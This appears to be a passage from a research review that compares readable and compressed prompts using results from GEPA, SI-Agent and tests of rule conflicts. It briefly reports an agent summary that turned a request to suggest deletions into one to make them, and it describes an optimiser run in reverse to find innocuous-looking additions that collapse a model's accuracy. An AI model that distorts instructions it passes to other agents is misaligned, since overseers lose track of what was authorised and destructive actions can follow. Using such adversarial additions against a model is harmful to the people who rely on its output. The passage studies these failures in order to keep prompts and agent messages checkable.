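The comparisons include GRPO and MIPROv2. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights, which nobody can read. MIPROv2 is an earlier optimiser that writes readable instructions and adds worked examples. IFBench is Pyatkin and colleagues' test of whether models follow less familiar rules.

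| Model | Method | Average of six tests | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 48.9 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | GEPA | 54.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | None | 53.0 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | MIPROv2 | 58.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | GEPA | 65.2 | 52.7 |

GEPA's readable prompts beat GRPO on every test except competition mathematics, and they were up to nine times shorter than MIPROv2's. But most of the improvement came from tasks such as answering questions using several documents. On IFBench, GEPA gained only 1.7 points with Qwen and 4.9 with GPT-4.1 Mini. A variant that merged successful prompts lowered Qwen's IFBench score to 28.2.

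The feedback seems essential, because average answer quality fell by 10 to 14 points when Cao and colleagues let Llama 2 models rewrite prompts however they chose, without any test results.

Agrawal and colleagues did not compare GEPA with unreadable prompts. In *SI-Agent*, Challagundla, Behl and colleagues (2025) compared readable instructions from their own optimiser with a soft prompt, which is a set of trained numbers placed before the text.

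| Task | Hand-written | SI-Agent | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, % correct | 74.2 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Coding, % correct | 48.3 | 60.8 | 65.2 |
| Questions needing several steps, % correct | 45.1 | 53.2 | 58.8 |
| Rewriting in another style, similarity score | 18.5 | 19.9 | 21.5 |

The soft prompt scored higher in every comparison, by 1.6 to 5.6 points. SI-Agent achieved about half to three quarters of the soft prompt's improvement over the hand-written instructions. If these figures are right, they are a fair estimate of how much performance is lost by keeping instructions readable on a fixed task with a clear score.

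The paper's results may not be right. It gives no test sizes and doesn't say which Llama 3 model produced which result. It also reports that Llama 3 solved only 18.5% of the mathematics problems with a bare task description, while the 8-billion-parameter version solved at least 58% of easy problems of this kind in Duan and colleagues' tests. A soft prompt requires access to a model's internals, so most users of commercial models can't use one anyway.

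### Finding contradictions and reviewing changes

Challagundla and colleagues name debugging, auditing and collaboration as reasons to keep instructions readable. They measured how readable their prompts were, but not whether readability helped anyone debug, audit or collaborate.

Contradictions are the simplest case. Anyone who reads "leave documentation as appropriate" next to "DO NOT add comments" can see the problem. Elder and colleagues distinguish such hard conflicts from soft ones, such as a request for at least 300 words with no word repeated, where a model can follow both rules but seldom does.

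The test for soft conflicts gives a model the same request with each pair of rules, and a program counts how often the model breaks at least one. The prompt's conflict score is the total of these counts divided by the number of rules. With ten rules, this score correlated only moderately with lower compliance (−0.37). The correlation was −0.79 with two rules, but that is nearly circular because the score then counts failures on the same two rules.

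This method would work equally well on shorthand, which weakens the claim that only a reader can find contradictions. But it needs a checking program for every rule, and someone who understands both conflicting rules still has to decide which one to change.

Readable text also lets a colleague compare the old and new versions of a prompt, but it doesn't make the effect of a change predictable. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless additions that lowered scores. In one case, it added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a mathematics prompt. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10% because it ended most answers with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. A reviewer would probably question the added remarks but would be unlikely to expect so large a drop.

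Ordinary edits can also affect whether a model follows an instruction. Dong and colleagues wrote ten variants of each IFEval prompt by rephrasing it, adding a compatible rule, or changing a detail such as the word limit. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten variants for only about 78% of them. Independent failures at the original rate would have given 66%, so the result is less worrying than it seems. Revised rules still need testing, because reading them doesn't show whether a model will follow them.

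### Tracing failures

GEPA's results are good evidence that a language model can use a readable record of a failure to improve a prompt. They don't show that people can do the same, or that an unreadable prompt would have prevented the improvement. Explaining a failure doesn't always help a model. When Elder and colleagues told a model why its answer had broken a rule, its corrections were slightly worse than when they only named the rule.

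The evidence that readable instructions help people comes from individual cases. Because Cho could read his list of banned praise, he could suspect it and replace it with a principle. In the honey example, the researchers found the fault by reading the model's answers, then connected it to the formatting instruction in the prompt. With a string like the one for star formation, they could have seen the bad answers but would have had to delete tokens one by one to find the cause. These cases make a strong argument for readable prompts, but they don't measure how much time such prompts save.

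### Moving to another model or agent

Readable prompts can keep much of their benefit on a different model. Prompts that GEPA wrote using only Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Evil twins, by contrast, often failed on models other than the one used to find them. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the meaning of the readable prompts didn't depend on one model's quirks.

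The best wording often depends on the model. Gonen and colleagues compared the ten most accurate prompts for OPT with the ten most accurate for Bloom in each task, and found that about three were on both lists, where chance would give about one. Cao and colleagues found that three Llama 2 models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests. An operator who changes models should therefore expect to retest the rules and perhaps reword them. If the rules are readable, the operator at least knows what each test should check.

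Messages between agents raise the same problem while work is in progress. In the email test by Wang and colleagues, one summary turned a request to suggest deletions into a request to make them. A supervisor could notice that change more easily in plain English than in BabelTele, which university students understood less well than Gemini did.

A model could translate the shorthand for the supervisor, but it can't recover what the shorthand left out. If a deadline is shortened to "30D", the model has to guess whether weekends count, and if the guess reads fluently, the supervisor may not notice that information was lost. The case for readable messages rests on this reasoning, not on a trial with human auditors.

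### When shorthand is reasonable

These benefits matter little for text that no person will read. If two agents exchange a million messages of 1,000 tokens each, at $1 per million input tokens, shortening the messages by 40% saves $400, enough for only a few hours of an engineer's time. But if each message stays in the prompt and the receiving agent processes it 50 times, the saving is $20,000 before any discount for caching. That could easily justify shorthand for search results or progress notes, provided it doesn't lead to longer answers or more reasoning.

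The safest arrangement is for the operator to keep the rules in plain language, generate the shorthand from them, and never edit the shorthand directly, just as programmers edit source code rather than the compiled program. After each change, the operator runs the same tests on both versions, so a lost "not" or "before" shows up as a difference in compliance. If the shorthand fails, the operator can immediately go back to the readable version.

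Even then, permissions and prohibitions are poor candidates for compression. They are usually short, so there is little to save, and a mistake in them can have serious consequences. In Tang's test, short English phrases saved nearly as much as tags, and anyone could still read them.
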